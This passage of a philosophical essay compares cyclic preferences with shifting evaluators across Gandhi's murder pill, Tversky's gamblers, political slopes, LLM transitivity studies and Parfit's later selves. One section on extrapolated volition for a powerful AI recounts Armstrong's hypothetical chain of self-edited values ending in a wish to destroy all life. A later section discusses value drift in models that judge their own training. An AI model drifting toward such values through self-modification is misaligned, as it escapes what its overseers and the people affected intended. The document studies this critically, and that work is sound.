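No single transitive ordering can match every Gandhi's preferences. An ordering that matches each Gandhi's preference about the pill he takes ranks every state above the one before. If it is transitive, it also ranks the murderer above the pacifist, which contradicts the original Gandhi's preference. If it instead ranks the pacifist above the murderer, as he does, it is cyclic, although no individual Gandhi has cyclic preferences. The same reasoning applies to any chain that goes wrong because the evaluator shifts, whatever the options contain.

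Writing someone's preferences as a single formula can hide this problem. Broome imagines someone for whom comfort is addictive, so their preferences between comfort and excitement depend on how much comfort they already have. With 60 units of comfort, they prefer a life with 60 of comfort and 40 of excitement to one with 40 of comfort and 60 of excitement. With 40 units of comfort, they prefer the second life. Comfort is both a cause of their preferences and one of the things they have preferences about. Broome shows that merging these two roles into one formula doesn't settle which life is better overall, because the same preferences can be written in several ways that give different formulas once merged. One formula rates the two lives as equal, and another favours the life with less comfort. The person has one ordering for each level of comfort they might be used to, and no overall ordering.

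Gandhi's formula has the same defect. Merging his present reluctance r with the reluctance x in the option gives m, so the murderer with $100 million beats the penniless pacifist by 100 to 0. Adding 10r to the original formula doesn't change any Gandhi's ranking, because he adds the same amount to every option. But merging r and x then gives m + 10x, and the pacifist wins by 1,000 to 100. The Gandhis' preferences don't determine which version to use.

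A better form of the objection would start from rankings that people really have. Philosophers and economists call preferences over situations "extended preferences" when the descriptions of those situations include the preferences someone has in them. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well‐being*, argue that the idea makes better sense than its critics have allowed. But extended preferences can differ between people. Broome would rather be an academic, with an academic's values and working conditions, than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's, and he expects that a financial adviser would prefer the opposite. One person's extended preferences can also change, since, as Voorhoeve notes, people can change their minds about which preferences it is good to have. In the model, Gandhi changes his mind about this with every pill.

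The objector could go further and include the judge in each option's description, so that "94%, as judged by the original" and "94%, as judged by 95%-Gandhi" count as different options. Then no two Gandhis disagree, because they never compare the same things. But we could no longer say that the original Gandhi objects to the state the last Gandhi ends up in, and that objection is what made the story puzzling.

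### Armstrong's ever wider altruism

Another slope comes from a debate about what a very powerful AI should try to do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense Fred wants box B. Yudkowsky extends this idea beyond single facts. A person's extrapolated volition is roughly what they would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". "Coherent" means that the AI would act only where different people's extrapolated wishes largely agree.

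Circular preferences can come up here too. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later explanation of the proposal, considers someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Its suggestions include giving them whatever they would pick from all three, or working out what they would ask for if they knew their preferences were circular. This person is a fixed evaluator whose preferences are circular before any extrapolation begins.

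In *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death* (2013), the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong worries about the extrapolation itself. He imagines a series of future selves who can edit their own motives. Armstrong 1 wants to care more about other people. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts caring more about animals. Armstrong 3 sees no reason to value humans above animals, so he makes himself care equally about every sentient creature. Armstrong 4 finds sentience too poorly defined a boundary and includes everything alive. Armstrong 5 notices that viruses blur the boundary of life, and decides to value all worthwhile things, including art. Armstrong 6 sees some beauty in everything, so he values everything. Armstrong 7 is distressed that animals eat each other and damage valuable rocks, so he decides to destroy all life and preserve the remaining objects in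 a world where nothing happens.

Armstrong says only that something like this could happen. He gives Armstrong 7's values no credit for having grown out of his own, since torture could presumably also bring him to accept any values. An imaginary critic replies that torture is different, because Armstrong would have followed this path willingly. Armstrong answers that now he knows where the path leads, he has to change which path he would want to follow. He isn't sure whether to give up becoming more altruistic, editing his motives, or learning and growing, since all three sound good.

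With his values frozen, Armstrong 1 clearly rejects the end of the chain, but Armstrong 7 endorses it, so at least some of the judges disagree. Yudkowsky's proposal has a safeguard for cases in which our later selves would predictably be horrified by what the AI had done. Armstrong 7 wouldn't trigger it, because he gets what he wants and only Armstrong 1 is horrified. Another part of the proposal might help Armstrong 1. Yudkowsky suggested that the harder it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the present person, the less power the wish should have, especially to make things happen rather than prevent them. But later in the same document he made this rule optional, because he feared that it would make his first design too hard to improve.

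*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* describes people who are more hopeful about where such changes lead. They think that, if the job is done properly, it shouldn't matter who does it, because there should be a "path-independent attractor-well", meaning that different starting points and routes would lead to much the same good outcome. The Gandhi model has no such attractor. A Gandhi who has dropped to 50 would go back up to 100 just as readily if someone paid him for each extra point of pacifism, so where he ends up depends on who makes the offers.

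### The first forbidden step

A commenter on Armstrong's post imagined a conversation in which someone shows a young AI the seven steps as an example of what extrapolation should not do. The AI asks which transition is the first forbidden one, and what general rule forbids it. The person admits to not being smart enough to answer and asks the AI to make them smarter. The AI agrees, but first asks for a general rule for telling which upgrades are safe, and the person can't supply one.

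The AI's first question is easy for Alexander's Gandhi. The original Gandhi would forbid the sixth pill, and his rule would be to lose no more than five points in total. Armstrong has no such answer, but other readers of his post suggested several. One picked the first step, because getting the first few right without knowing what one was doing would be a strange coincidence. Another rejected the move to equal concern for all sentient creatures, saying such equality is impossible. A third thought the last step was plainly wrong, while the earlier ones at least had reasons behind them.

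Part of the difficulty is that "sentient", "alive" and "worthwhile" are vague. Armstrong 4 and Armstrong 5 each argue that because a boundary is blurred, it can't matter which side of it something is on. This is the same mistake as concluding that everyone is tall because no single millimetre makes the difference. Some step in the series of value changes can be wrong even if nobody can say which wrong step came first. One reader also pointed out that creatures can be sentient to different degrees, so an unclear boundary is no reason to treat them all alike.

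Armstrong could make this mistake even if his values never changed. He could argue from dogs to insects, then to bacteria, then to rocks, find each step reasonable, and still reject the conclusion. He wouldn't need cyclic preferences to do this, just as Elson's shepherd didn't need them to end the day without a cairn. Extrapolated volition is supposed to make people smarter, and a smarter Armstrong would probably notice the bad argument.

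But being smarter wouldn't stop the judge from shifting. Suppose scientists could measure sentience exactly, and each Armstrong chose to care about creatures one notch lower on the scale than his predecessor. Armstrong 1 could then name the notch at which he would stop, as Gandhi can name the sixth pill. A later Armstrong could know the same facts, reason without mistakes, and still go past that notch, because he would care about the creatures on the other side. Similarly, an upgrade that makes the person in the imaginary conversation smart enough to name the forbidden step might also change what they want to forbid.

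## Telling the two structures apart from observed choices

Alexander tells his readers what the original Gandhi thinks of the sixth pill, but someone who could only watch Gandhi take the pills would have to guess. Similarly, an observer who sees a person give up A for B, B for C and C for A cannot tell from these swaps alone whether the person has one unchanging set of cyclic preferences or held three transitive rankings one after another.

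Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) describes a car buyer who at first wants the simplest model, for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering, which brings the price to $2,167, and the difference seems negligible. The buyer then adds a radio for $47, power brakes for $64, and so on, until the car costs $2,593. Now they might prefer the simplest car again, because the accessories together aren't worth $504 to them. Tversky thought the buyer's preferences were circular. But he admitted that when people make each choice only once, a change in taste along the way can always explain their choices.

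### Tversky's gamblers

Tversky solved this problem by having people make the same choices many times. He used five gambles, a to e. Gamble a offered a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00, and each later gamble added 1/24 to the chance and took 25 cents off the prize, so e offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Participants saw the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some of them to ignore the small difference in chance between neighbouring gambles and choose the bigger prize, but to choose the better chance when the gambles were far apart. Such a person would prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e, but e to a.

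Tversky tested this on 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who showed signs of the pattern. Over five weekly sessions, they chose 20 times between the gambles in each of the ten possible pairs. He shuffled the pairs and mixed in other gambles so that nobody would simply repeat a remembered answer.

One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight participants had a cycle in their most frequent choices, and Tversky found five of these results statistically significant. Another participant explained that he took the bigger prize when two gambles were close and the better chance of winning when they were far apart. He apparently followed one rule throughout, which suggests a fixed evaluator, but the evidence for this is his explanation, which isn't part of the choice percentages.

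### A dissertation adviser with three classrooms

Tversky counted a person as preferring x to y if they chose x more than half the time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) show how this rule can mislead in *Transitivity of Preferences*. They imagine Jim, a doctoral student who meets his adviser three times a week and offers her a choice of two places each time. She picks the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. Jim begins to doubt that she is rational. She explains that she picks whichever place is closer to where she has just been teaching. She teaches next to the alumni centre on Mondays, the library on Wednesdays and the coffee shop on Fridays.

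Her ranking is transitive on any given day, but it changes from day to day. Her choices over many weeks form a cycle for the same reason that the votes of a city dweller, a suburbanite and a villager would.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore ask whether any mixture of transitive rankings could have produced a person's choices. Write P(x over y) for the probability that the person chooses x when offered x and y. If every choice comes from some transitive ranking, then any three options satisfy the triangle inequality:

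P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1.

To see why, suppose someone always follows the same ranking, so each probability is 0 or 1. The left side can exceed 1 only if the first two probabilities are 1 and the third is 0. That would mean preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, which no transitive ranking allows. If the person uses different transitive rankings at different times, each probability is an average over those rankings. The left side is then an average of numbers that are at most 1, so it is also at most 1.

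| Who is choosing | x over y | y over z | x over z | Left side | Most frequent choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with a fixed cycle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | Circular |
| Someone who uses the three rankings of homes equally often | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | Circular |
| Bob's adviser | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 | Transitive |
| Someone with a cycle that runs backwards half the time | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Tied |

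In the homes example, x is the village, y the suburb and z the city. The left side is exactly 1 however often the person uses each of the three rankings, but the most frequent choices no longer form a cycle once the person uses one ranking more than half the time.

Jim is thinking of switching to the adviser of another student, Bob. Bob's adviser picks the alumni centre over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni centre over the coffee shop 70% of the time. No mixture of transitive rankings could produce these choices, even though they look more sensible than those of Jim's adviser. Anyone who always chooses from a transitive ranking, and makes the first two choices that often, must pick the alumni centre over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time.

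### What the gamblers' choices show

For Tversky's participant with the 85% figures, the left side of the inequality never exceeds 1.15, far below the value of 2 that a fixed cycle would produce. With only 20 choices per pair, an excess this small could easily be due to chance. Regenwetter and colleagues found that six of the eight participants violated the inequality at least once, but only one did so by a statistically significant amount. Tversky had also picked these eight because they seemed prone to cycles.

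Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They raised the prizes to 2007 values and added two groups of gambles, one for cash and one for prizes such as film rentals and paperbacks. Each student's choices were tested separately for each of the three groups, making 54 tests. Only two showed a significant violation of the inequality, both from the same student. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone could produce about that many.

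Most of these people may have had transitive preferences that varied from one choice to the next, but passing the test doesn't prove it. The person in the last row of the table has cyclic preferences at every moment and still passes easily, because the two opposite cycles cancel out. Regenwetter and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also fit their data, though they consider varying transitive preferences the simpler explanation. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) show that some random ways of choosing among three options rarely produce a cycle. Seeing few cycles is therefore weak evidence that someone has a fixed, transitive ranking.

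Other gambles may produce cycles more reliably. Suppose lottery A pays $2, $4 or $9, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7, with each prize equally likely. A pays more than B, B pays more than C, and C pays more than A, each with probability 5/9. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more has cyclic preferences, although their rule never changes. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around this kind of paradox. They found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference, even after they considered explanations in which people's preferences were transitive but variable.

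### Which questions the observer asks

In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) points out that Regenwetter and colleagues assume people draw at random from their mixture of preferences each time they choose. This is fairly plausible when the pairs are shuffled, as Tversky's were, but it is false in a chain of approved steps because each offer depends on the steps the person has already taken.

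Suppose an observer records only the moves that the person with three homes makes. In every round, the person chooses the suburb over the city, the village over the suburb, and the city over the village. The left side of the triangle inequality is 2, the same as for a fixed cycle, even though the person's ranking was transitive in each home. Recording a hundred rounds would only make the observer more confident in the wrong conclusion that the person's preferences are intransitive.

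The observer needs to ask about all three pairs before the person makes any move, which amounts to the frozen-values test. The city dweller will give transitive answers, while the coffee drinker's answers will form a cycle even before the first swap. Repeating the questions after each move shows whether the move changed the answers.

### Staying up late

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Alexander calls his late-night computer game "pretty much the same process" as the murder pill. Time and his hyperbolic discounting replace the pill.

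To test this comparison, suppose the player gains 6 units of enjoyment from every ten minutes of play after midnight and loses 10 units to tiredness the next day. As a hyperbolic discounter, he counts anything beyond the next ten minutes at half its value. At eight in the evening, every ten minutes of play after midnight therefore looks like a loss of 2 (3 − 5 = −2). At midnight, playing until 12:10 is worth 6 − 5 = 1, so he wants to do it. Playing from 12:10 to 12:20 is still worth −2, so he plans to stop at 12:10. But at 12:10 the next ten minutes are again worth 1, so he wants to keep playing.

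At midnight, he ranks bedtimes, from best to worst, as 12:10, 12:00, 12:20. At 12:10, he prefers 12:20 to 12:10. Each ranking is transitive and he endorses both steps, yet at midnight he would rather go to bed at once than at 12:20. This fits the formula for a shifting evaluator, so Alexander is right that the two cases have a lot in common.

The formula doesn't include the cause of the shift, which differs between the two cases. If Gandhi refuses the first pill, he remains the original Gandhi. But if the player switches off the computer at midnight, 12:10 still comes, and he may lie in bed wanting ten more minutes. His choice to play didn't create the evaluator who wants to go on, because the passage of time would have done so anyway. Strictly speaking, the game therefore falls outside the definition of a shifting evaluator.

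An observer could check whether time or the game changed the player's preferences by having him stop at midnight and sit quietly until 12:10. If he then wants to play until 12:20, time has changed his preferences. If only people who kept playing want to go on, the game has changed their preferences. Both probably happen with a game that is good at making people want one more turn.

The player's options are better described by clock time than by how much longer he plays, because how tired he will be tomorrow depends on when he actually goes to bed. If we used how much longer he plays, we could say that his preferences never change, since at any moment he would most like to stop in ten minutes. But "in ten minutes" means 12:10 at midnight and 12:20 at 12:10.

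The observer can also distinguish the hyperbolic discounter from the self-torturing video-game player whose preferences really are cyclic. Watching them won't help, because both keep playing, but the observer could ask each of them well in advance whether they would rather stop at a given point or play a little longer. The player with cyclic preferences would choose to play longer in every such pair, while the hyperbolic discounter would choose to stop and change his mind only when the moment came.

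### Slopes in politics

Groups of voters complicate this further, because the person who supports the first step may not be the one who takes the next. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as a case in which decision A, which you might like, makes it materially more likely that others will bring about decision B, which you oppose. He sets aside Gandhi's problem, in which you fear that you yourself will come to support B.

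One of Volokh's examples is a gun register that leads to the confiscation of guns. The register might lead people to see owning a gun as a privilege the government grants and can take away. Volokh calls this an attitude-altering slope. If we treat the electorate as a single evaluator, the first law changes the preferences that evaluator uses to judge the second, as a pill does for Gandhi.

The register might also make confiscation cheaper, because the government would know which houses have guns. Volokh classes such cost-lowering slopes among his "multi-peaked" slopes, which can occur without anyone's values changing. Suppose an electorate is divided equally into three groups:

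| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderates | Register | No controls | Confiscation |
| Supporters of gun control | Confiscation | Register | No controls |
| Opponents of half measures | No controls | Confiscation | Register |

The third group would rather have no controls. But they think a register is a waste of money unless the government uses it, so once it exists they would rather go on to confiscation. Their preferences have two peaks, because their approval falls between no controls and a register, then rises between a register and confiscation.

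Different two-thirds majorities prefer a register to no controls, confiscation to a register, and no controls to confiscation. The country can therefore vote for a register and then for confiscation, and end up with a policy that most voters consider worse than no controls. Each voter's preferences are transitive and stay the same, but the majority's preferences are cyclic. If we treat the electorate as one evaluator, its preferences are fixed but cyclic. This cycle could not occur if every voter's preferences were single-peaked along a shared ordering of the options.

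The two votes would look the same on either kind of slope, so the observer would need a poll, taken before the first vote, in which voters compare a register with confiscation on the assumption that the register already exists. On the multi-peaked slope, most voters already prefer confiscation in this poll, whereas on the attitude-altering slope they come to prefer it only after living with the register.

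The vote shares are of limited help, because whether the data look cyclic depends on whether the observer counts voters or records only which side won each vote. The shares are two thirds, two thirds and one third. They satisfy the triangle inequality, so an observer who counts voters would correctly conclude that each voter could have a transitive ranking. If the observer records only the winners, the left side of the inequality is 2, which violates it.

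Volokh also describes how a gun register could lead to confiscation without changing anyone's values or costs. A burdensome register might discourage people from buying guns, which would leave fewer gun owners to vote against confiscation. Like the religious minorities in Alexander's imaginary country, individual voters could keep the same preferences while the balance of power changed. An observer would have to follow the same people over time, because comparing two polls of different people could lead the observer to mistake a change in who owns guns for a change in individual preferences.

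### One language model, many questions

Researchers have recently begun to run these tests on AI language models. Models are convenient to test because an experimenter can ask the same question in separate conversations, where the model has no memory of its earlier answers. Its earlier choices therefore can't change its later ones unless someone retrains it.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave gambles, including Tversky's, to ten versions of Meta's older Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. They varied the wording and collected 60,000 choices. They ran 300 tests of whether the most frequent choices were transitive and 300 of whether a mixture of transitive rankings could explain the choices. Only 11 of the 600 tests gave substantial evidence against transitivity. All 11 involved models that Meta had trained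 further to chat or follow instructions, and seven involved the same small model. Six involved questions that gave chances as percentages and prizes with a dollar sign, so the wording may have mattered as much as the gambles.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) found that cycles become rarer as models become more capable, but a newer model can still give inconsistent answers when the questions are harder. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs violated seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness and not physically hurting people. Each model answered six sets of questions in two orders, giving 60 sets of answers.

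In 36 of the 60 sets of answers, the answers that the model favoured fitted a single ranking. Only eight sets matched a single ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair, and six of those came from GPT-5.2. A mixture of transitive rankings could explain only 13 sets. The favoured answers in a set can fit a single ranking even when no such mixture explains the whole set, as with Bob's adviser.

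Changing which wrong came first altered the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one case, physical harm went from the worst wrong to the second least bad. This probably doesn't reflect either a change or a cycle in a model's values, since the order of two sentences has no moral significance. The models also had to answer without reasoning first, and they might do better if they could reason.

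When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models appeared to have a transitive ranking. The averages for Google's Gemini could even have come from a mixture of transitive rankings, although none of the 12 sets could on its own. Pooling the sets made inconsistent answers look transitive, much as the two opposite cycles in the earlier table cancel out. This is the reverse of what happened with Jim's adviser, whose transitive preferences looked circular when the days were pooled.

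In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven models on jokes, moral dilemmas about a runaway car, city populations and isotope half-lives. If a model had one ranking and made independent random errors, then whenever it usually chose x over y and y over z, it should choose x over z at least as often as it made either of those choices. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the wording and order of the questions stayed the same. In the car dilemmas, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

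Jim's adviser would break the same rule, so breaking it doesn't show that a model has cyclic preferences. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several transitive rankings and use different ones at different times. A statistical model with up to five rankings often predicted held-out answers better than one with a single ranking. Both statistical models assume transitive rankings, so comparing them doesn't rule out real cycles.

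A model can use several rankings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, seemed to use some rankings that made Denver the third largest American city in the test and another that made it the 41st, which looks like confusion about Denver's size.

These studies can reveal inconsistent choices and sometimes suggest whether a cycle or a mixture is more likely. But they all test a fixed evaluator, so they can't show what a series of approved changes would do to a model. Song and colleagues suggest letting a model see its earlier choices, which could show whether its preferences change within a conversation.

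### Models trained on their own judgements

The closest equivalent to Gandhi's pills is a model that helps judge its own training. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simple version mathematically. In each round, the current model scores possible responses by how likely it is to give them, and training makes the high-scoring responses more likely. The resulting model then does the scoring in the next round.

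Each step changes the evaluator, but not necessarily how it ranks responses. If training only made likely responses likelier and unlikely ones less likely, the new model would rank them as the old one did, with more confidence. The evaluator would shift in the relevant sense only if training reordered the responses, perhaps because learning from some of them changed how the model scored others. The analysis is theoretical and includes no measurements of human or AI values.

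Evidence that models' values differ is easier to find than evidence that a model approved the change. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) compares successive releases of the GPT, Qwen and Llama models, and finds that later releases express more tightly clustered values. But people decided how to build each release, and the comparison does not show that the earlier model preferred its successor. In contrast, *Value Drifts* (2025) studies preference training in which the judgements came from outside the model. That training did little to change the values set by earlier fine-tuning.

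*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure a change in the judge directly. Models often score responses against written criteria such as "factual accuracy", and may come to apply the same words differently as training goes on. The survey suggests keeping a fixed set of responses, having the judge score them again after each round, and calculating

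drift = 1 − the correlation between the new scores and the original ones.

Drift is 0 if the judge scores the responses as it did at the start, and 1 if the new scores are uncorrelated with the old ones. According to the survey, nobody has yet validated this measure. It would also miss a judge becoming equally stricter about every response, because the old and new scores would still be perfectly correlated.

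The measure also couldn't detect cyclic preferences, because giving each response a single score ranks them all in order, which rules out cycles. To look for both structures, researchers would have to have the judge choose between every pair of responses in the fixed set after each round. They would also have to have the original judge compare the first model's responses with the last model's, since a judge can change a lot without leading to a result the original judge would have rejected.

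## Whose judgement of the whole chain should count

Suppose Roy, a racist, works in a warehouse where everyone is white. A better-paid job comes up on a mixed crew, and he takes it for the money. His new colleagues turn out to be good company, so he joins their football team, and after a season he starts inviting some of them home. Ten years later he gives a happy speech at his daughter's wedding to a black teammate's son. Roy would have turned the job down if he had known that it would change him into someone who would be happy to give that speech.

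Roy's chain fits the formula for a shifting evaluator as well as Gandhi's slide into murder does, but most people would say that Roy's ended well and Gandhi's ended horribly. The formula picks out chains whose end the first evaluator would reject. It can't show that such a chain is bad, because the first evaluator may be wrong.

When Roy at thirty and Roy at forty disagree about the wedding, we need some way to choose between them. We could side with whichever Roy is choosing now, side with the older Roy, average their judgements, or look for a standard that depends on neither. Cyclic preferences don't raise this problem, because the coffee drinker is the only judge of the three cups.

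### The person who is choosing now

Derek Parfit's present-aim theory supports counting the judgement of the person who is choosing now. In its simplest form, people have most reason at any given time to do whatever best serves the aims they have at that time. The original Gandhi therefore has good reason to avoid becoming a murderer, and the murderer's future contentment gives him no reason to go ahead unless he cares about it now. *Parfit's P* notes that this is a family of theories, and Parfit preferred a "critical" version, which allows that some aims are irrational.

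According to the rival Self-interest Theory, people should do whatever is best for themselves, counting every part of their future equally. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, tests the theory on Proximus, who cares more about the near future and so will accept a worse pain in order to postpone it. Defenders of the theory can't criticise him just by pointing out that a later pain hurts no less, because the same is true of someone else's pain, and under the theory people may care more about their own. They need another argument to show why people may care whose pain it is but not when it occurs. A person who gives special weight to their present values can defend themselves in the same way.

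*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) gives the most sympathetic case for the present self. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He regards his ideals as essential to him, and wants her to think of a husband who has lost them as someone else. In middle age he loses them and asks her to let him revoke the document.

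The person who received a promise can usually release the person who made it. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, gives the example of a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later contrary order, but who later tells them to retreat. The troops should obey the later order. A smoker who begs for the cigarettes he asked a friend to withhold is different, because addiction clouds his judgement. The landowner's judgement is not clouded, so his wife can think herself still bound only if she thinks that, in some sense, the man asking is not the man she promised. Parfit finds this a natural way to see it, much as a historian might divide Russia's past into the Empire and the Soviet Union.

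This explains what the wife might owe the young man, but it doesn't show that he was right about the land. Suppose Roy at thirty had signed a document leaving his savings to a segregationist league, and had made his wife promise never to let him revoke it. If he asked her at forty to tear it up, few of us would want her to refuse out of loyalty to the man she married. We probably sympathise with the young Russian largely because we like his ideals. Parfit also came to describe the case in the young man's favour. In 1973 the young man called the landowner his "later self", but by 1984 he was calling him his "corrupted later self", which assumes that the change was for the worse.

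Small steps make it even harder to say when one self has replaced another. Parfit distinguishes connectedness, which consists of direct links such as remembering an experience or keeping a character trait, from continuity, which requires only an unbroken chain of such links. People can be continuous with an earlier self whose experiences they no longer remember. Each Gandhi is closely connected to the next, so no single pill replaces one man with another, even though the original's pacifism is gone by the end.

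Under the present-aim theory, too, each Gandhi has reason to act on his current values. The original Gandhi has reason to prevent the sixth pill and 95%-Gandhi has reason to take it, so both can follow the theory correctly and still disagree about the whole chain.

Present values don't always seem to be the right ones to decide by, either. Pettigrew imagines Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety if he pays an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety. If he decides by his present tastes, he might pay for a trip he won't want when the time comes. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, agrees with Parfit that future reasons sometimes have authority over a present decision, but thinks Parfit was only partly right about when our intuitions give them that authority.

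### What the later person may have learned

The later evaluator has usually seen more than the earlier one, and the philosopher Thomas Douglas uses this to criticise slippery-slope arguments. He writes about a group and its descendants, but his reasoning also applies to one person's earlier and later selves.

A typical argument of this kind has two premises. If we do something mild now, our descendants will do something extreme, and we should not bring it about that they do. Critics usually attack the first premise. Douglas grants it and argues that, if it is true, it gives us some evidence that the second premise is false. He gets there through three propositions:

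1. If our descendants would choose the extreme act, that is evidence that they would sincerely believe they should do it.
2. If they would sincerely believe this, that is evidence that they would be right.
3. If they should do it, that is evidence that we should bring it about that they do.

The first proposition allows for exceptions, since people sometimes act from weakness or under coercion. But believing they should do something generally makes people more likely to do it, so their choice is some evidence of that belief.

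The second needs more support, because a belief isn't evidence merely because someone holds it. A clairvoyant's forecast of the end of the world, unlike a meteorologist's forecast of rain, isn't evidence. So we need to know whether our descendants would be better placed to judge than we are. The disagreement alone doesn't settle this, since we could disagree in the same way whichever side knew better. But our descendants will have lived with the mild practice, so they will know more about its risks and benefits, and they will probably have heard more arguments about the extreme one.

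The third proposition assumes that if our descendants should do something, it is because doing it is objectively good, so we have a reason to promote it too. This assumption fails under the present-aim theory, because what people should do depends on their own aims. Douglas replies that if such a theory is true, our descendants' choice is no evidence either way about what we should do. But if some acts are objectively good, their choice is evidence in favour of the extreme act. As long as we aren't sure which kind of theory is true, their choice therefore still counts, on balance, in favour of that act.

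One might object that if we refuse the mild act, our descendants may refuse the extreme one, and that their refusal should count as equal evidence against it. Douglas answers that those descendants would have no experience of the mild act, so we would have little reason to think they were better informed than we are.

His historical example is a Protestant preacher in the United States who argued against abolishing slavery. The preacher warned that freedom might lead to further rights and eventually to black men serving as governors, legislators and judges. If the preacher was right about the consequences, the later decisions he dreaded were evidence that he was wrong to dread them.

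Douglas calls this evidence only a *prima facie* reason, which other reasons may outweigh or cancel. It has little force when the extreme act is plainly wrong, as with killing patients against their will. Someone who believes voluntary euthanasia will lead to such killing must already think the practice will corrupt our descendants. By corruption Douglas means a process, such as addiction, that makes people worse at judging or stops them acting on their sincere judgements. A person who expects one packet of cigarettes to make them a regular smoker shouldn't treat their later choice to smoke as expert advice. But gene therapy might lead to genetic enhancement simply because people learn what the technology can do, and in that case Douglas thinks their choice deserves some weight.

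Roy is better informed at forty than he was at thirty. He has spent ten years with people he had judged from a distance, and much of what he believed about them was false. Gandhi, by contrast, learns nothing about murder from his pills. The pills may not count as corruption by Douglas's definition, because the murderer he becomes could know all the facts, reason well and act on his sincere views. But the murderer is no better placed to judge killing than the pacifist was, so nothing supports the second proposition.

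### Approval produced by the change

Even a well-informed later self can be a poor guide, though Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with a case where consulting that self works. She is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, realises that tomorrow she will be glad if she worked, and concludes that she should work. The reasoning is good because the same fact, that working would be better, explains both why she will be glad and why she should work.

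Suppose instead that a drug would lead her to make terrible choices and be happy with them. She would be glad she took it, but only because the drug had warped her perceptions. Harman sets this case aside as too easy, since the gladness would be unreasonable. Harman is more interested in a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a child. If the girl has one now, she will love the child and be glad that it exists. Her gladness will be reasonable and won't depend on any mistake. Harman still thinks the girl should wait. If she waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad about that too, so reasoning from her future gladness would support both choices.

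The girl's reasoning seems to rely on a principle Harman calls Reflection for Desires. According to this principle, if you reasonably expect that you will later reasonably prefer something, and that you won't be in a worse position to know or evaluate, you should prefer it now. A similar principle may hold for beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter doesn't change. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change as our attachments change. The mother loves a particular child whom the girl does not yet love, so the mother's preference is reasonable for her but not for the girl.

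The strength of the later feeling doesn't settle whose judgement should count either. Harman imagines Mary, who is barely coping with four children. A fifth would make the whole family considerably worse off, yet Mary would be more intensely glad to have had the child than she would be to have prudently stopped at four.

Harman's case closest to Gandhi's is someone thinking of joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. They like their habit of challenging authority and don't mind being a little lazy. Service would make them tough and respectful of authority, and make them value those traits. Harman thinks being glad later that they joined is weak evidence for joining if the gladness comes from being unable to identify with the person they would otherwise have become. Many people would still find it a good reason to join.

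This criticism is a bigger problem for Douglas's third proposition than for the second, which is about beliefs and which it doesn't refute. A woman who had a child at fourteen can correctly believe that it is reasonable for her *now* to be glad she did. At fourteen, she could have agreed with that and still waited. In the same way, descendants who have built their lives around a practice might be right to continue it even though we would be wrong to start it. To use their choice as evidence, we need to know how much of it comes from what they have learned and how much from what they have become attached to.

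Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, finds the same weakness in decisions parents make for their children. An old clown from the Fratellini family reportedly went on television and blessed his father for breaking his legs when he was a child, so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted this gratitude, but it would not have justified what he did. Howard thinks the child's future attitudes can help justify such a decision only if we consider them across all the relevant futures, including those in which his legs are never broken and he perhaps takes up another trade.

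The problem also arises in public policy. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a government may "nudge" people towards choices that leave them better off by their own judgement. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses L. A. Paul and Sunstein's worry that a nudge can change the values by which people later approve of it.

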